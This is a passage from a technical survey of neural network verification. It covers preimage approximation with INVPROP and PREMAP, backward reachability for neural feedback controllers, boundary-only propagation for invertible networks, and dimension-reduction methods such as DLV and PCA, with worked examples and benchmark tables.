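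y ≤ (8x₁ + 12)/7.

For y to be at least 1.5, x₁ must be at least −0.1875.

Forward bound propagation can finish one layer before it starts the next, because each layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers. With an output constraint, they also depend on later layers, so tightening one layer's bounds can help tighten those of any other layer. INVPROP therefore goes through all the layers repeatedly, like the contraction methods above. In an experiment on a control system, this repetition made the hidden bounds about a hundred times tighter and reduced the volume of the outer set by a factor of about 10,000.

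In the running example, further rounds raise the bound to 0.008 and then to 0.13, but the triangles keep it from exceeding 1/3, below the true limit of 0.5. Splitting the box along x₂ = 0 makes one neuron stable in each half, and repeated tightening then converges to 0.5.

Even the exact limit leaves some error, because the smallest convex set that contains the preimage is the rectangle [0.5, 1] × [−1, 1], which has 1.78 times the preimage's area. The rectangle includes points such as (0.5, 0), where y is only 1. To exclude more of these points, the verifier has to split the input region and use the union of several convex sets. If it splits the region along x₂ = 0, the best such union has 1.33 times the preimage's area.

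### What INVPROP achieved and where it struggles

A double integrator is a simple control problem in which the state is a position and a velocity and the controller chooses the acceleration. Kotha and colleagues asked from which states the system would hit an obstacle up to ten steps later. With 40 half-spaces, INVPROP's outer set had 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage, whose volume they estimated from a million samples. The best earlier tool, ReBreach-LP, produced a set 4,021 times as large as the preimage, although it also split the input region. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds and ReBreach-LP took 42.9.

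On a quadrotor model with six state variables, INVPROP took about a third as long as ReBreach-LP and returned a much smaller outer set. The text reports a 257-fold improvement, but the printed volumes, 0.064 and 0.0000249, differ by a factor of about 2,570.

They also tested a classifier with an extra output for inputs unlike its training data, and enclosed the inputs that it accepts as familiar, which form a non-convex preimage. Without splitting the input region, exact optimisation with mixed-integer programs gave a volume ratio of 1.47 after 1,562 seconds, and INVPROP's looser bounds gave 4.39 after 3.8 seconds. Splitting the region into four parts reduced INVPROP's ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds, a smaller enclosure than exact optimisation produced without splitting.

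For robustness proofs, the target is the set of wrong answers. Adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN increased the number of proofs on four MNIST networks from 149 to 154 out of 200. Kotha and colleagues ran a larger test on a 167,000-neuron version of the object detector YOLO. Of the 116 problems that needed tightening, α,β-CROWN alone solved 48 within five minutes each, and with INVPROP it solved 6 more.

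Kotha and colleagues name several limits of INVPROP. With many inputs, it works best when the outer set is a box, which needs two half-spaces per input, and less well for rounder shapes such as spheres. Refining every layer takes time that grows with the square of the depth, because each layer's bounds require a pass through the whole network. They therefore applied the output constraint only to the last two hidden layers on YOLO. Splitting the input region may also become impractical with many inputs.

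### PREMAP: bounds from both sides

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes inner and outer sets from the same kind of linear bounds. Suppose the target is g(x) ≥ 0, and back-substitution gives linear functions L and U such that L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) on a region. Every input in the region with L(x) ≥ 0 reaches the target, so these inputs form an inner set. Every input in the region that reaches the target satisfies U(x) ≥ 0, so this inequality defines an outer set. With several output constraints, the inequalities for each set together define a polytope.

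For the target y ≥ 1.5 in the running example, the upper bound gives x₁ ≥ −0.5 again. The lower bound gives the inner set

α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 1.5.

With both slopes at 1, the condition is x₁ ≥ 0.75. The resulting strip, [0.75, 1] × [−1, 1], covers 8/9 of the preimage, more than the inner box at the start of this section. With both slopes at 1/2, the condition becomes x₁ ≥ 1.5, which no point in the box satisfies. With both at 0, it becomes 0 ≥ 1.5, which is never true, even though zero slopes gave the best lower bound on y over the whole box.

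PREMAP tunes the slopes for volume rather than for the worst input, as robustness verifiers do. It estimates the volume by sampling points in the region and finding the share that lies in the polytope. Gradient methods can't use a plain count of these points because a small change in a slope usually leaves it unchanged. PREMAP instead passes each point's smallest constraint value through a sigmoid, so that a point just outside the polytope counts for more than one far outside it. In the example with both slopes at 1/2, the inner set is empty, but the sigmoid values still show that increasing the slopes together brings the constraint closer to the box.

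### Splitting where the most volume is missing

A single polytope usually approximates the preimage poorly, so PREMAP divides the region and computes a polytope for each part. It always splits the part with the largest estimated gap in volume between the polytope and the true preimage. When splitting on inputs, it tries each input and keeps the split with the best score. When splitting on neurons, it picks the neuron that divides the part most evenly. The polytopes never overlap, and their union is a valid approximation no matter when the program stops.

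In the running example, splitting the second neuron gives two inner sets. The condition is still x₁ ≥ 0.75 where x₁ ≥ x₂, and becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 where x₁ ≤ x₂. This split raises the coverage from 8/9 to 17/18. Splitting the first neuron as well makes the description exact.

A split can also reduce coverage. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) stated in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, the first version of the method, that the covered volume never decreases. The 2025 version no longer guarantees this, and the running example shows why. Suppose the verifier picks the slopes that enclose the smallest area, starting with both at 1. If it cuts the box along x₂ = 0, the second neuron's interval in the upper half is [−2, 1], for which the rule picks slope 0. The inner set there shrinks to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, and the same happens in the lower half with the neurons exchanged.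 Total coverage falls from 8/9 to 4/9, a loss that keeping the old slopes would have avoided.

### How PREMAP compares

On networks for a vertical collision avoidance system, the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret took an average of 6,363 seconds and produced 131 polytopes. PREMAP covered 91% of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds. On a simple parking task with two inputs, INVPROP computed slightly tighter outer sets than PREMAP in less time.

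Zhang and colleagues then compared PREMAP with an updated version of INVPROP that can also compute inner approximations, using networks that controlled three simulated systems. In the table, coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by that of the preimage, so the ideal value is 1. The coverage targets for PREMAP were at least 0.75 for inner approximations and at most 1.25 for outer ones.

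| System | Set | INVPROP: polytopes, coverage, time | PREMAP: polytopes, coverage, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Inner | 81; 0.760; 19.8 s | 25; 0.766; 13.3 s |
| Cartpole | Outer | 196; 1.119; 224.7 s | 8; 1.242; 5.8 s |
| Lunar lander | Inner | 256; 0.756; 325.2 s | 12; 0.759; 8.1 s |
| Lunar lander | Outer | 221; 1.378; 358.4 s | 90; 1.247; 50.2 s |
| Aircraft rejoin | Inner | 295; 0.441; 360.7 s | 20; 0.765; 12.7 s |
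| Aircraft rejoin | Outer | 205; 1.876; 361.2 s | 13; 1.232; 8.8 s |

PREMAP was faster in every row, even though it does not use the output constraint to tighten hidden layers. Its choice of splits apparently mattered more than that tightening. INVPROP's outer set for Cartpole was tighter, but took almost 40 times as long to compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's splitting with INVPROP's tightening.

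For low-dimensional systems, splitting inputs required far fewer polytopes than splitting neurons. One aircraft problem, for example, needed 2 instead of 226. PREMAP splits neurons for MNIST because its images have 784 inputs. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09, the inner approximation covered only 16.5% of the preimage if the bounds ignored the split constraints. Including these constraints through multipliers, as β-CROWN does, raised coverage to 75.1%. The multipliers made almost no difference to outer approximations. When an attacker could change a patch of 8 × 7 pixels in a corner arbitrarily, even the version with multipliers covered only 21.4% of the preimage.

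### Proving a proportion

An inner set can also prove that a property holds for at least a given share of the inputs. In the running example, the strip x₁ ≥ 0.75 covers 12.5% of the input box, which proves that y ≥ 1.5 on at least that share. The true share is about 14.1%. An outer set for the same target can only give an upper limit on the share.

Zhang and colleagues call this quantitative verification. Their method, PREMAP, refines the inner set until its volume reaches the required share. With neuron splitting, the method is complete for piecewise-linear networks, because the inner set is exact once every neuron is stable. In one test, PREMAP verified in 5.6 seconds that a collision avoidance network gives the intended advice in 90.8% of a chosen region, above the required 90%. A similar result for the lunar lander took 429 seconds and 120 polytopes.

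The polytopes contain only inputs that reach the target, but PREMAP estimates their coverage by sampling. In one MNIST test, α,β-CROWN could not decide robustness within its time limit, while PREMAP found two polytopes that covered 100% of the region, up to sampling error. This does not prove robustness, because the samples could miss a thin sliver outside the polytopes that contains a misclassified image. When a proportion is close to the threshold, a strict proof also needs a guaranteed volume for the polytopes instead of an estimate. The polytopes do not overlap, so a verifier can add their individual volumes to get the total.

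### Accepting a small error

Marzari and colleagues (the 2025 group) give up certainty about individual inputs to handle harder problems. Their method, RF-ProVe, labels random inputs by running the network and trains decision trees to separate those that reach the target from those that do not. The trees divide the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe tests each promising box with

n = ln δ / ln R

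random samples. It accepts the box only if all n samples reach the target. If less than a share R of the box reached the target, this would happen with probability below Rⁿ = δ. For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, 688 samples are enough, whatever the number of inputs. But up to 1% of an accepted box may still miss the target, and the result can be wrong with probability δ. Such a box is therefore not an inner set in the strict sense.

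This is good enough when a later step checks the result. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a similar search while training a network that marks safe states for a control system. The search finds regions where the network may be wrong, and the training program checks each state it samples from them. Including some correct states in a region only wastes samples, but missing a region can leave errors in place. An exact verifier makes the final decision about safety.

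### States that may reach a target and states that must

A controller runs in a loop. It reads the current state, chooses an action, and the system moves to a new state, which the controller reads in the next step. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write the next state as

x′ = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)δ,

where F describes the system, u is the neural network, δ is here the length of a time step, and ε is a disturbance such as wind. Because ε can take any value in a given set, one state can have many successors, and "the states that lead to the target" has two meanings:

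- A state is in the may-reach set if at least one possible disturbance leads to the target.
- A state is in the must-reach set if every possible disturbance leads to the target.

Suppose each step moves a vehicle from x to x − 1 + ε, with ε between −0.2 and 0.2, and the target is [0, 1]. One step earlier, the may-reach set is [0.8, 2.2] and the must-reach set is [1.2, 1.8]. Two steps earlier, they are [1.6, 3.4] and [2.4, 2.6]. Three steps earlier, the must-reach set is empty, because the disturbances can total as much as 0.6 in either direction and the target is only 1 wide.

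To prove that a system avoids an unsafe region, the verifier must show that no starting state lies in an outer approximation of the may-reach set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it must show that every starting state lies in an inner approximation of the must-reach set. Confusing the two sets can produce false proofs. If [0, 1] were unsafe, a vehicle at x = 2 could enter it, since a disturbance of −0.2 takes the vehicle to 0.8. But 2 lies outside the must-reach set, so a verifier that checked only that set would wrongly classify this starting state as safe.

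In *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, a January 2026 outline of the method, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues defined only the must-reach set. But they computed outer sets by minimising and maximising each state variable over all allowed disturbances. These sets enclose the may-reach set. The FABRIC paper, published in March, defines both sets.

### How errors build up over time

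The simplest way to go back several steps is to enclose the previous states in a box and use that box as the next target. Each box discards the relationships between state variables, so the error grows as it does for boxes pushed forward. For example, if each step of the system applies the earlier map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) and the target is [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the box never shrinks, while the exact set halves in width every two steps back. After ten steps back, the box has 1,024 times the area of the exact set.

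A verifier can avoid this by treating several steps as one problem, although this makes the optimisation problem larger. Akinwande and colleagues take this approach, using mixed-integer programs that describe the controller exactly and enclose the system's nonlinear motion between piecewise-linear bounds. Their method for outer sets, DRiPy, starts with the system's whole operating range. It computes a box around the may-reach set, recomputes the enclosure of the motion on that smaller box, and repeats until the volume hardly changes.

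They compared DRiPy with an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, over five steps. On a model of an aircraft's attitude with six state variables, DRiPy's box had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of HyBReach-MILP's and took less time to compute. On a car model called Unicycle, DRiPy's box was over 40 times smaller. Part of the difference on these two systems arose because HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time and had to report looser bounds. On TORA, a simpler model of a cart, DRiPy's box was 3.5 times smaller but took about five seconds to compute, compared with one second for HyBReach-MILP.

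### Finding and checking inner boxes

For inner sets, Akinwande and colleagues guess a box and check it forwards. If an outer approximation of the states that follow from the box lies inside the target, every state in the box must reach the target. The check makes the result sound however the program found the box. They propose three ways to find candidates:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box around its centre until the check succeeds.
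- CRISP samples states from the outer box, keeps those that reach the target, and takes the largest box inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the sampled states that miss the target.

The methods differ on the running network with target y ≥ 1.5. The best outer box is [0.5, 1] × [−1, 1], centred at (0.75, 0). Any box of positive width around this centre contains points with x₁ just below 0.75 and x₂ = 0, where y is below 1.5, so SHARP finds nothing. With dense samples, CRISP proposes nearly the whole outer box, because the convex hull fills in the gap between the two corners of the preimage, and the check fails. CLEAN proposes a box close to the best choice, the strip x₁ ≥ 0.75, but may have to shrink the box slightly to pass the check.

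Such irregular preimages were uncommon in the experiments. Of the three methods, CRISP found the largest certified box on eight of the nine problems, and CLEAN did on the ninth. An earlier tool, BURNS, found larger inner sets on TORA but took several times as long. It found none on the car and aircraft models.

### Meeting in the middle with FABRIC

FABRIC divides a time horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the starting states and B backward steps from the goal. It proves that the system reaches the goal by showing that the forward set after F steps lies inside the must-reach set B steps before the goal. In the vehicle example, the starting set [2.45, 2.55] leads to [1.25, 1.75] after one step. This lies inside the must-reach set [1.2, 1.8], so the vehicle is certain to be in [0, 1] after two steps.

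A proof that the system avoids an unsafe region must show that no forward set touches that region and that the set after F steps is disjoint from every may-reach set for up to B remaining steps. These two conditions cover the whole horizon, because a run that became unsafe after step F would have to be in one of those may-reach sets at step F.

Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so Akinwande and colleagues used at least three quarters of the steps for the forward part. They compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone, which can check the goal and the unsafe region in a single run, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controller on each system.

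| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, unsafe region | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

FABRIC completed the two checks together 3.7 times as fast on this Unicycle problem and about 2.2 times as fast with the smaller controllers. On the aircraft, it was faster only for the unsafe region and took about twice as long overall. On TORA, forward analysis was so fast that the backward steps only added work. Akinwande and colleagues chose by hand how to divide the analysis between forward and backward steps and left automating that choice to future work.

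FABRIC's advantage also depends on the forward method. In September 2026, three of its four authors published CLIPPER, a forward method that applies branch and bound to the network and the system's motion together. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that CLIPPER verified a Unicycle benchmark in 79 seconds without any backward steps. OvertPoly, the forward method FABRIC builds on, took 3,941 seconds, about 50 times as long. CORA, which uses zonotopes instead of boxes, took 13 seconds, probably because the set of possible states rotates as the car turns and boxes fit a rotated set poorly. The comparison did not include FABRIC, so it is unclear whether backward steps would still save time with these faster forward methods.

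## When propagating only the boundary is enough

Splitting an input box into a grid tightens the bounds, but most cells in a fine grid lie in the interior. For some networks, a verifier can skip these cells and propagate only the boundary. *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis* describes this method for systems governed by differential equations. In *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022), Liang, Ren and colleagues applied it to networks that are homeomorphisms, meaning continuous, one-to-one maps with a continuous inverse. Their longer paper, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023), relaxes that condition.

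### Why the verifier can skip the interior

Suppose a network f has as many outputs as inputs and is continuous and one-to-one on a closed, bounded region X. By invariance of domain, a classical theorem of topology, f maps the interior of X to an open set. Every interior point of X therefore maps to an interior point of the image, so every output on the boundary of the image must come from an input on the boundary of X.

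Proving a property this way also requires the acceptable set Y to have a suitable shape. A set defined by linear inequalities, as in robustness problems, is enough. Suppose some output p violates one of these inequalities, aᵀy ≤ b. Let q be an output with the largest value of aᵀy, so that q violates it too. Then q must lie on the boundary of the image, because from an interior point one could move a little further in the direction a. So q comes from a boundary input, which is impossible if the verifier has shown that all boundary inputs have outputs in Y.

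The same reasoning covers any convex Y. Liang and colleagues require only that Y be simply connected, meaning it is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. This condition is enough in the plane but not in three dimensions. For example, suppose a network returns its three inputs unchanged, X is the cube [−1, 1]³, and Y is the set of points at a distance between 1 and 2 from the origin. This shell is simply connected and contains all six faces of the cube, but the input (0, 0, 0) produces an output outside it.

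Properties about avoiding an obstacle have the same difficulty, because the image can contain the obstacle. If the obstacle is in one piece and the boundary's outputs miss it, the obstacle lies either wholly inside the image or wholly outside it. The verifier must then also show that one point of the obstacle has no preimage in X.

### A network that folds its input

Propagating only the boundary can fail when a network is not one-to-one. For example, the network y = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) maps both end points of [−1, 1] to 1. A verifier that propagated only these points would verify that y ≥ 0.5 on the whole interval, although x = 0 gives y = 0. The network folds the interval at 0, so this interior point maps to an end point of the image [0, 1].

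### Securing invertibility

Some architectures are one-to-one by design. An invertible residual network uses layers of the form x + g(x), where g maps any two inputs at distance r to points at most cr apart, for a fixed c < 1. The layer's outputs for those two inputs are therefore at least (1 − c)r apart.

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) uses a network f to define how a state changes over time, ẋ = f(x). The input is the starting state and the output is the state at a fixed later time. If f is Lipschitz, only one trajectory passes through each state, so running time backward from the output recovers the input. A proof in *The Influence of the Memory Capacity of Neural DDEs* (2025) follows this reasoning and shows that the map from input to output and its inverse stretch distances by at most a factor that grows exponentially with the elapsed time.

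For other networks, Liang and colleagues compute the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. They use interval arithmetic to check that its determinant is nonzero throughout X, and take this as proof of a homeomorphism. The test needs derivatives, so they do not apply it to ReLU networks.

A nonzero determinant guarantees only that the map is one-to-one near each point. For example, the map

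(x₁, x₂) ↦ (e^(x₁) cos x₂, e^(x₁) sin x₂)

has the determinant e^(2x₁), which is never zero, yet it sends both (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to (1, 0). If a verifier cuts the region into small cells and tests each one, every cell can pass although the map as a whole is not one-to-one.

A single calculation over a whole box can give the global result. For any two inputs in the box,

f(x) − f(x′) = M(x − x′),

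where M is the average Jacobian along the line between them. Each entry of M lies in the interval that bounds that entry over the box. If no matrix with entries in these intervals has determinant zero, M(x − x′) is nonzero whenever x and x′ differ, so f is one-to-one on the box. In the example above, a box that includes a full turn fails this test, because the intervals allow the zero matrix.

The local test is still useful when Y is convex. At an interior input where the determinant is nonzero, small changes to the input can move the output in every direction. Such an input therefore cannot produce the output furthest in the direction a, which is all the proof above requires.

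### Keeping only the part that fails the test

When the Jacobian determinant may be zero somewhere in the input region, a verifier can drop the parts of the interior where the determinant is certainly nonzero and propagate the rest along with the boundary. For y = x² on [−1, 1], the derivative is zero only at x = 0, where the function folds the interval, so the verifier can keep just the two end points and a small interval around 0.

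Liang and colleagues tried this on a network with two inputs, seven tanh neurons and two outputs. They divided the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] into 40,000 cells, of which 31,473 passed the determinant test. They had to propagate the 8,527 cells that failed and 544 that passed but touched the boundary, 9,071 in total. Their theorem requires the network to be one-to-one on all the removed cells together. Testing the cells separately does not establish this, but the local argument is enough when Y is convex.

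The determinant test also takes time. On a deeper network with two inputs, 54% of the region still had to be propagated. The test took 10.4 seconds and the propagation took 25.2, for a total of 35.6 seconds, compared with 47.3 seconds for propagating the whole region in 50 parts.

### Open maps

A classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs cannot be a homeomorphism. But the proof uses only the fact that the network sends open sets to open sets, and a map with this property is called an open map. It may send some boundary inputs to the interior of the image, which does no harm. Liang and colleagues prove that a network is an open map if

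- no layer has more neurons than the layer before it,
- every weight matrix has full rank, and
- every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

Checking the rank of each matrix takes far less computation than bounding a determinant over a region.

The running network meets the first two conditions, since its layers have 2, 2 and 1 neurons. It also meets the third if leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 replaces ReLU. On each edge of the input box, neither pre-activation changes sign, so the output is exactly linear:

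| Edge | Output |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| x₂ = 1 or x₂ = −1 | 1.01x₁ + 0.99 |
| x₁ = −1 | −0.02 |

The exact range is therefore [−0.02, 2], which proves y ≤ 2.5 without any relaxation. Linear bounds on the whole box give only y ≤ 2.99.

ReLU is not an open map, because it sends every number between −2 and −1 to 0. The conclusion still holds when Y is defined by linear inequalities. For every positive slope, the leaky network's largest value of aᵀy over X equals its largest value over the boundary. As the slope approaches 0, the leaky network's outputs converge uniformly on X to those of the ReLU network, so the two maxima are also equal for ReLU. Checking the four edges is therefore enough to prove y ≤ 2 for the original running network. This argument does not cover the network for |x|, because its hidden layer is wider than its input.

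If a network widens first and narrows later, a verifier can start propagating only the boundary at the widest layer. Liang and colleagues did this with a network whose layers have 2, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. They enclosed the first hidden layer's values in a four-dimensional box and propagated its eight faces, which made the two output intervals 5% and 10% narrower than plain interval arithmetic did. If a verifier stops partway to form a new region, it has to fill in the interior again, for instance with a convex set around the faces' images, because those images alone would not satisfy the covering condition.

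### When the boundary takes less work

A box with d inputs has 2d faces, each of dimension d − 1. Cutting every input's range into k parts gives kᵈ pieces for the whole box and 2d·kᵈ⁻¹ for its boundary, so the boundary has fewer pieces only if k > 2d. In a two-input example, Liang and colleagues needed 10,000 cells for the whole square and 400 for its edges (k = 100). Without splitting, propagating the boundary takes 2d runs instead of one.

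Each face also fixes one input, which tends to tighten its bounds, so the boundary may need less splitting. The table shows how much splitting three networks needed before the proof succeeded, and how long the final round took. The proofs use zonotopes for the neural ODE and polynomial zonotopes for the two sigmoid networks.

| Network | Whole region | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral neural ODE, 2 inputs | 49 parts; 671 s | 16 parts; 221 s |
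| Sigmoid network, 2 inputs | 64 parts; 95.5 s | 20 parts; 28.5 s |
| Sigmoid network, 3 inputs | 8 parts; 5.9 s | 6 parts; 4.4 s |

The reported savings of 72%, 72% and about 35% include the failed rounds with coarser splits. For the final rounds alone, the savings are 67%, 70% and 26%. With two inputs, the methods should break even at k = 4, where both have 16 pieces. There, propagating the boundary took 94% as long as propagating the whole region on the spiral and 96% as long on the sigmoid network. Without splitting, it took nine times as long on the spiral.

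Propagating only the boundary helps little when a network has many inputs. The box around an MNIST image has 1,568 faces, and each face still lets 783 pixels vary. Tests on open maps with random weights are consistent with this. For networks with four or five inputs, using faces narrowed the output intervals of DeepZ, the zonotope method, by an average of 10% to 18%. With 80 inputs, the average was 2% to 6%, although those tests also used smaller input boxes. (The paper's text gives 25% to 40% for DeepZ, which does not match its tables.) The gains were larger for Verisig 2.0, a tool that encloses outputs with polynomials. On the small networks, using faces narrowed its intervals by an average of 24% to 81%, and the boundary version was faster in three of six cases.

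### Recent work on neural differential equations

In *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) compared propagating whole regions with propagating only their boundaries, using CORA, which propagates zonotopes, and TIRA, which propagates intervals. TIRA computes the lower and upper bounds together by solving one differential equation with twice as many variables as the original system. The sizes below are for the first two state variables, and smaller sizes mean tighter bounds.

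| Tool | Measure | Spiral, 2 variables: whole → boundary | Attractor, 5 variables: whole → boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Size | 1.61 → 1.15 | 1.33 → 1.18 |
| CORA | Time | 19.6 s → 70.8 s | 13.2 s → 109.1 s |
| TIRA | Size | 24.59 → 12.05 | 2.29 → 2.29 |
| TIRA | Time | 0.66 s → 2.84 s | 0.83 s → 7.06 s |

The time rose roughly in proportion to the number of faces, four for the spiral and ten for the attractor. *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sayed, 2026) presents the boundary as a way to reduce computation, but here its only benefit was tighter bounds, and it had no benefit for TIRA on the attractor. A fairer comparison would also split the whole region into as many parts as the boundary has faces, which the test did not do.

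The later verifier by Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, *TNODEV* (2026), splits the whole input region and does not use its boundary. In their test on a cart that balances a pole, with 12 state variables, always cutting the widest range produced 1,019 parts and took 164 seconds. Weighting each range by a bound on the derivatives with respect to that variable reduced this to 32 parts and 56 seconds. So well-chosen cuts can avoid most of the kᵈ cells that are the reason for using only the boundary. Liang and colleagues (2023) had verified a property of a 12-variable cart-and-pole system in 7,401 seconds by propagating the 24 unsplit faces of the input region, after a single run on the whole region failed. The two studies used different propagation methods, so comparing their times does not isolate the effect of using the boundary.

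Exact verification can be hard even when a network is invertible. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves this for neural ODEs with five state variables. Deciding whether a discretised trajectory from the starting region enters a given set within T steps is NP-complete if T counts towards the size of the problem. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide this in every case.

Monotone networks require even less propagation than invertible ones. If no output ever decreases when an input increases, the exact range of each output can be found from just two corners of the box, the bottom corner, where every input is at its minimum, and the top corner, where every input is at its maximum. This holds for any number of inputs. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) extends this approach to networks built as a difference of two monotone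 functions, p − q. The upper bound is p at the top corner minus q at the bottom corner, and the lower bound swaps the corners, so two forward passes are enough. For |x| on [−1, 1], p = ReLU(x) and q = −ReLU(−x) give the bounds [0, 2]. This interval is twice as wide as the true range, [0, 1], but it includes 0, which evaluating |x| only at the end points would miss.

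## Reducing the number of dimensions without losing the guarantee

Most of the methods above slow down sharply as the number of inputs, neurons or generators grows, so verifiers try to leave out parts of the problem. The proof still holds for the original network if the verifier encloses every value those parts can take. If the verifier instead fixes those parts at one value, the proof covers only some inputs, and if it alters the network, the proof covers only the altered network.

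### Searching only selected neurons

DLV, the layer-by-layer search from 2016, could not vary every neuron in a large layer. In the layer where the search starts, Huang and colleagues compute the average activation and select the neurons whose values are furthest from it. They expected that changing these extreme values would be most likely to change the class. For each neuron selected in one layer, DLV then looks at the neurons in the next layer that depend on it and selects the one furthest from that layer's average. Selected neurons vary within an interval around their current values, and the others stay fixed.

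The resulting region can easily violate the covering condition. In the running network, the input (0, 1) gives the hidden activations (1, 0). If DLV selects the first neuron, lets it vary over [0, 2] and holds the second at 0, the searched region is a line segment. The input (1, 0) produces (1, 1), which is not on the segment, and widening the first neuron's interval would not include it. If the network's output were a₂ alone, the output would be 0 along the whole segment, although a₂ reaches 2 on the input box.

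Huang and colleagues argue that a large enough region will always satisfy the condition, which is true if the unselected neurons may take any value. But DLV's steps still change only the selected neurons, so the search never tests most of such a region.

The selected neurons are usually still too many to search together, so DLV divides them into non-overlapping groups, called features, and assumes that the features are independent. If the groups have d₁, …, dₘ neurons, one search over 2^(d₁+…+dₘ) combinations becomes m searches over 2^d₁, …, 2^dₘ combinations. For 150 neurons in ten groups of 15, the total falls from about 10⁴⁵ combinations to 327,680.

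Independence is a strong assumption, because searching each neuron separately can miss violations that require changing several together. For example, the property y ≤ 1.5 is false, and the input (0.5, 0) has hidden activations (0.5, 0.5). If each neuron can vary over [0, 1], changing either one alone gives at most y = 1.5, so neither separate search finds a violation. Changing both can give (1, 1) and y = 2, a real violation that the input (1, 0) produces. DLV also tests some combined changes, either in one fixed order (single-path search) or in many orders (multi-path search). These searches can find violations like this one, but they test only a sample of the combinations.

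### What the search found on image networks

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on an MNIST network with 21,632 neurons in its first hidden layer. DLV selected at most 150 of them, under 1%, and changed each by at most 1. For most images, changing fewer than 100 neurons was enough to change the class. With a limit of 40 changes, DLV could reach the output layer without finding a misclassification and report the image as safe. That result covers only changes to the selected neurons.

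In a larger test on 500 images, they varied the limit on the number of neurons.

| Neurons that DLV could change | Images for which it found a misclassification | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 52.3% | 0.19 |
| 150 | 79% | 0.22 |
| 450 | 98% | 0.27 |

These percentages measure how often DLV found an error, not how often it proved robustness. When DLV could change 75 neurons, 47.7% of the images passed, but only 2% passed when it could change 450. Most of the images that passed the smaller search therefore had a misclassified neighbour that DLV could reach by changing more neurons, though that neighbour may be further from the original. JSMA, which uses the network's derivatives to choose which pixels to change, was a stronger attack than DLV, succeeding on 99% of the images at an average distance of 0.11.

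On VGG16, the largest network in the tests, DLV could change up to 20,000 of the 3,211,264 neurons in the second layer. For one picture of a street sign, changing 6,346 neurons made the network classify it as a birdhouse. For another, DLV found no misclassification and reported the picture as safe, although more than 99% of the layer's neurons were never selected.

### Keeping only the principal components of the input

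Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. These directions p₁, p₂, … are perpendicular and have length 1. Encoding an image x keeps only its coordinates rᵢ = pᵢᵀx along the first k directions, and decoding produces the image r₁p₁ + … + rₖpₖ from them.

In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) combined PCA with an exact method that turns a ReLU network into a decision diagram. Each inner node of the diagram tests a linear inequality, and each end node contains an affine function. The diagram becomes too large for the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, so they used PCA to reduce the number of dimensions.

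One way to reduce the number of dimensions is to search only the images that differ from x only along the first k components. Any misclassified image found this way is a real counterexample, but finding none doesn't rule out misclassified images in other directions. In the running example, inputs with x₁ = 0 give y = |x₂|, which never exceeds 1, so the property y ≤ 1.5 holds on that line even though the input (1, 0) violates it.

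Another way is to alter the network so that it encodes and decodes every image before classifying it. The altered network depends on only k numbers, and a verifier can prove its robustness in k dimensions. The result then has to be translated back into pixels. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the coordinate rᵢ changes by at most ε‖pᵢ‖₁, where ‖pᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of pᵢ. So if the class stays the same whenever each coordinate changes by at most δ, it also stays the same for all pixel changes up to

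ε = δ / max ‖pᵢ‖₁.

With 784 pixels, the maximum is at most √784 = 28. For the first six components of MNIST it is about 20, so proving a radius of 0.3 in the coordinates guarantees a radius of 0.015 per pixel. This conversion works only for proofs, because a class change within 0.3 in the coordinates may need pixel changes larger than 0.015.

This is a complete proof for every image in the pixel region, but it applies only to the altered network. If the network in the running example first replaced x₁ with 0, it would return |x₂| and satisfy y ≤ 1.5 on the whole box, although the original network does not. Nolte and colleagues do not consider this a drawback if the altered network is accurate enough to replace the original.

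Reducing the number of dimensions lowers accuracy. Training a new network directly on the encoded images loses less accuracy than altering a finished network, but the new networks reached only 46% with two components and 74% with six, compared with 91% for the same architecture on full images. Accuracy stayed at about 90% when the number of inputs was cut by a factor of ten, but that leaves far more than six inputs. The decision diagrams also grew, from 51 nodes for the region around one image with two components to about 4,600 for the region around a different image with six.

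### Learned codes and statistical guarantees

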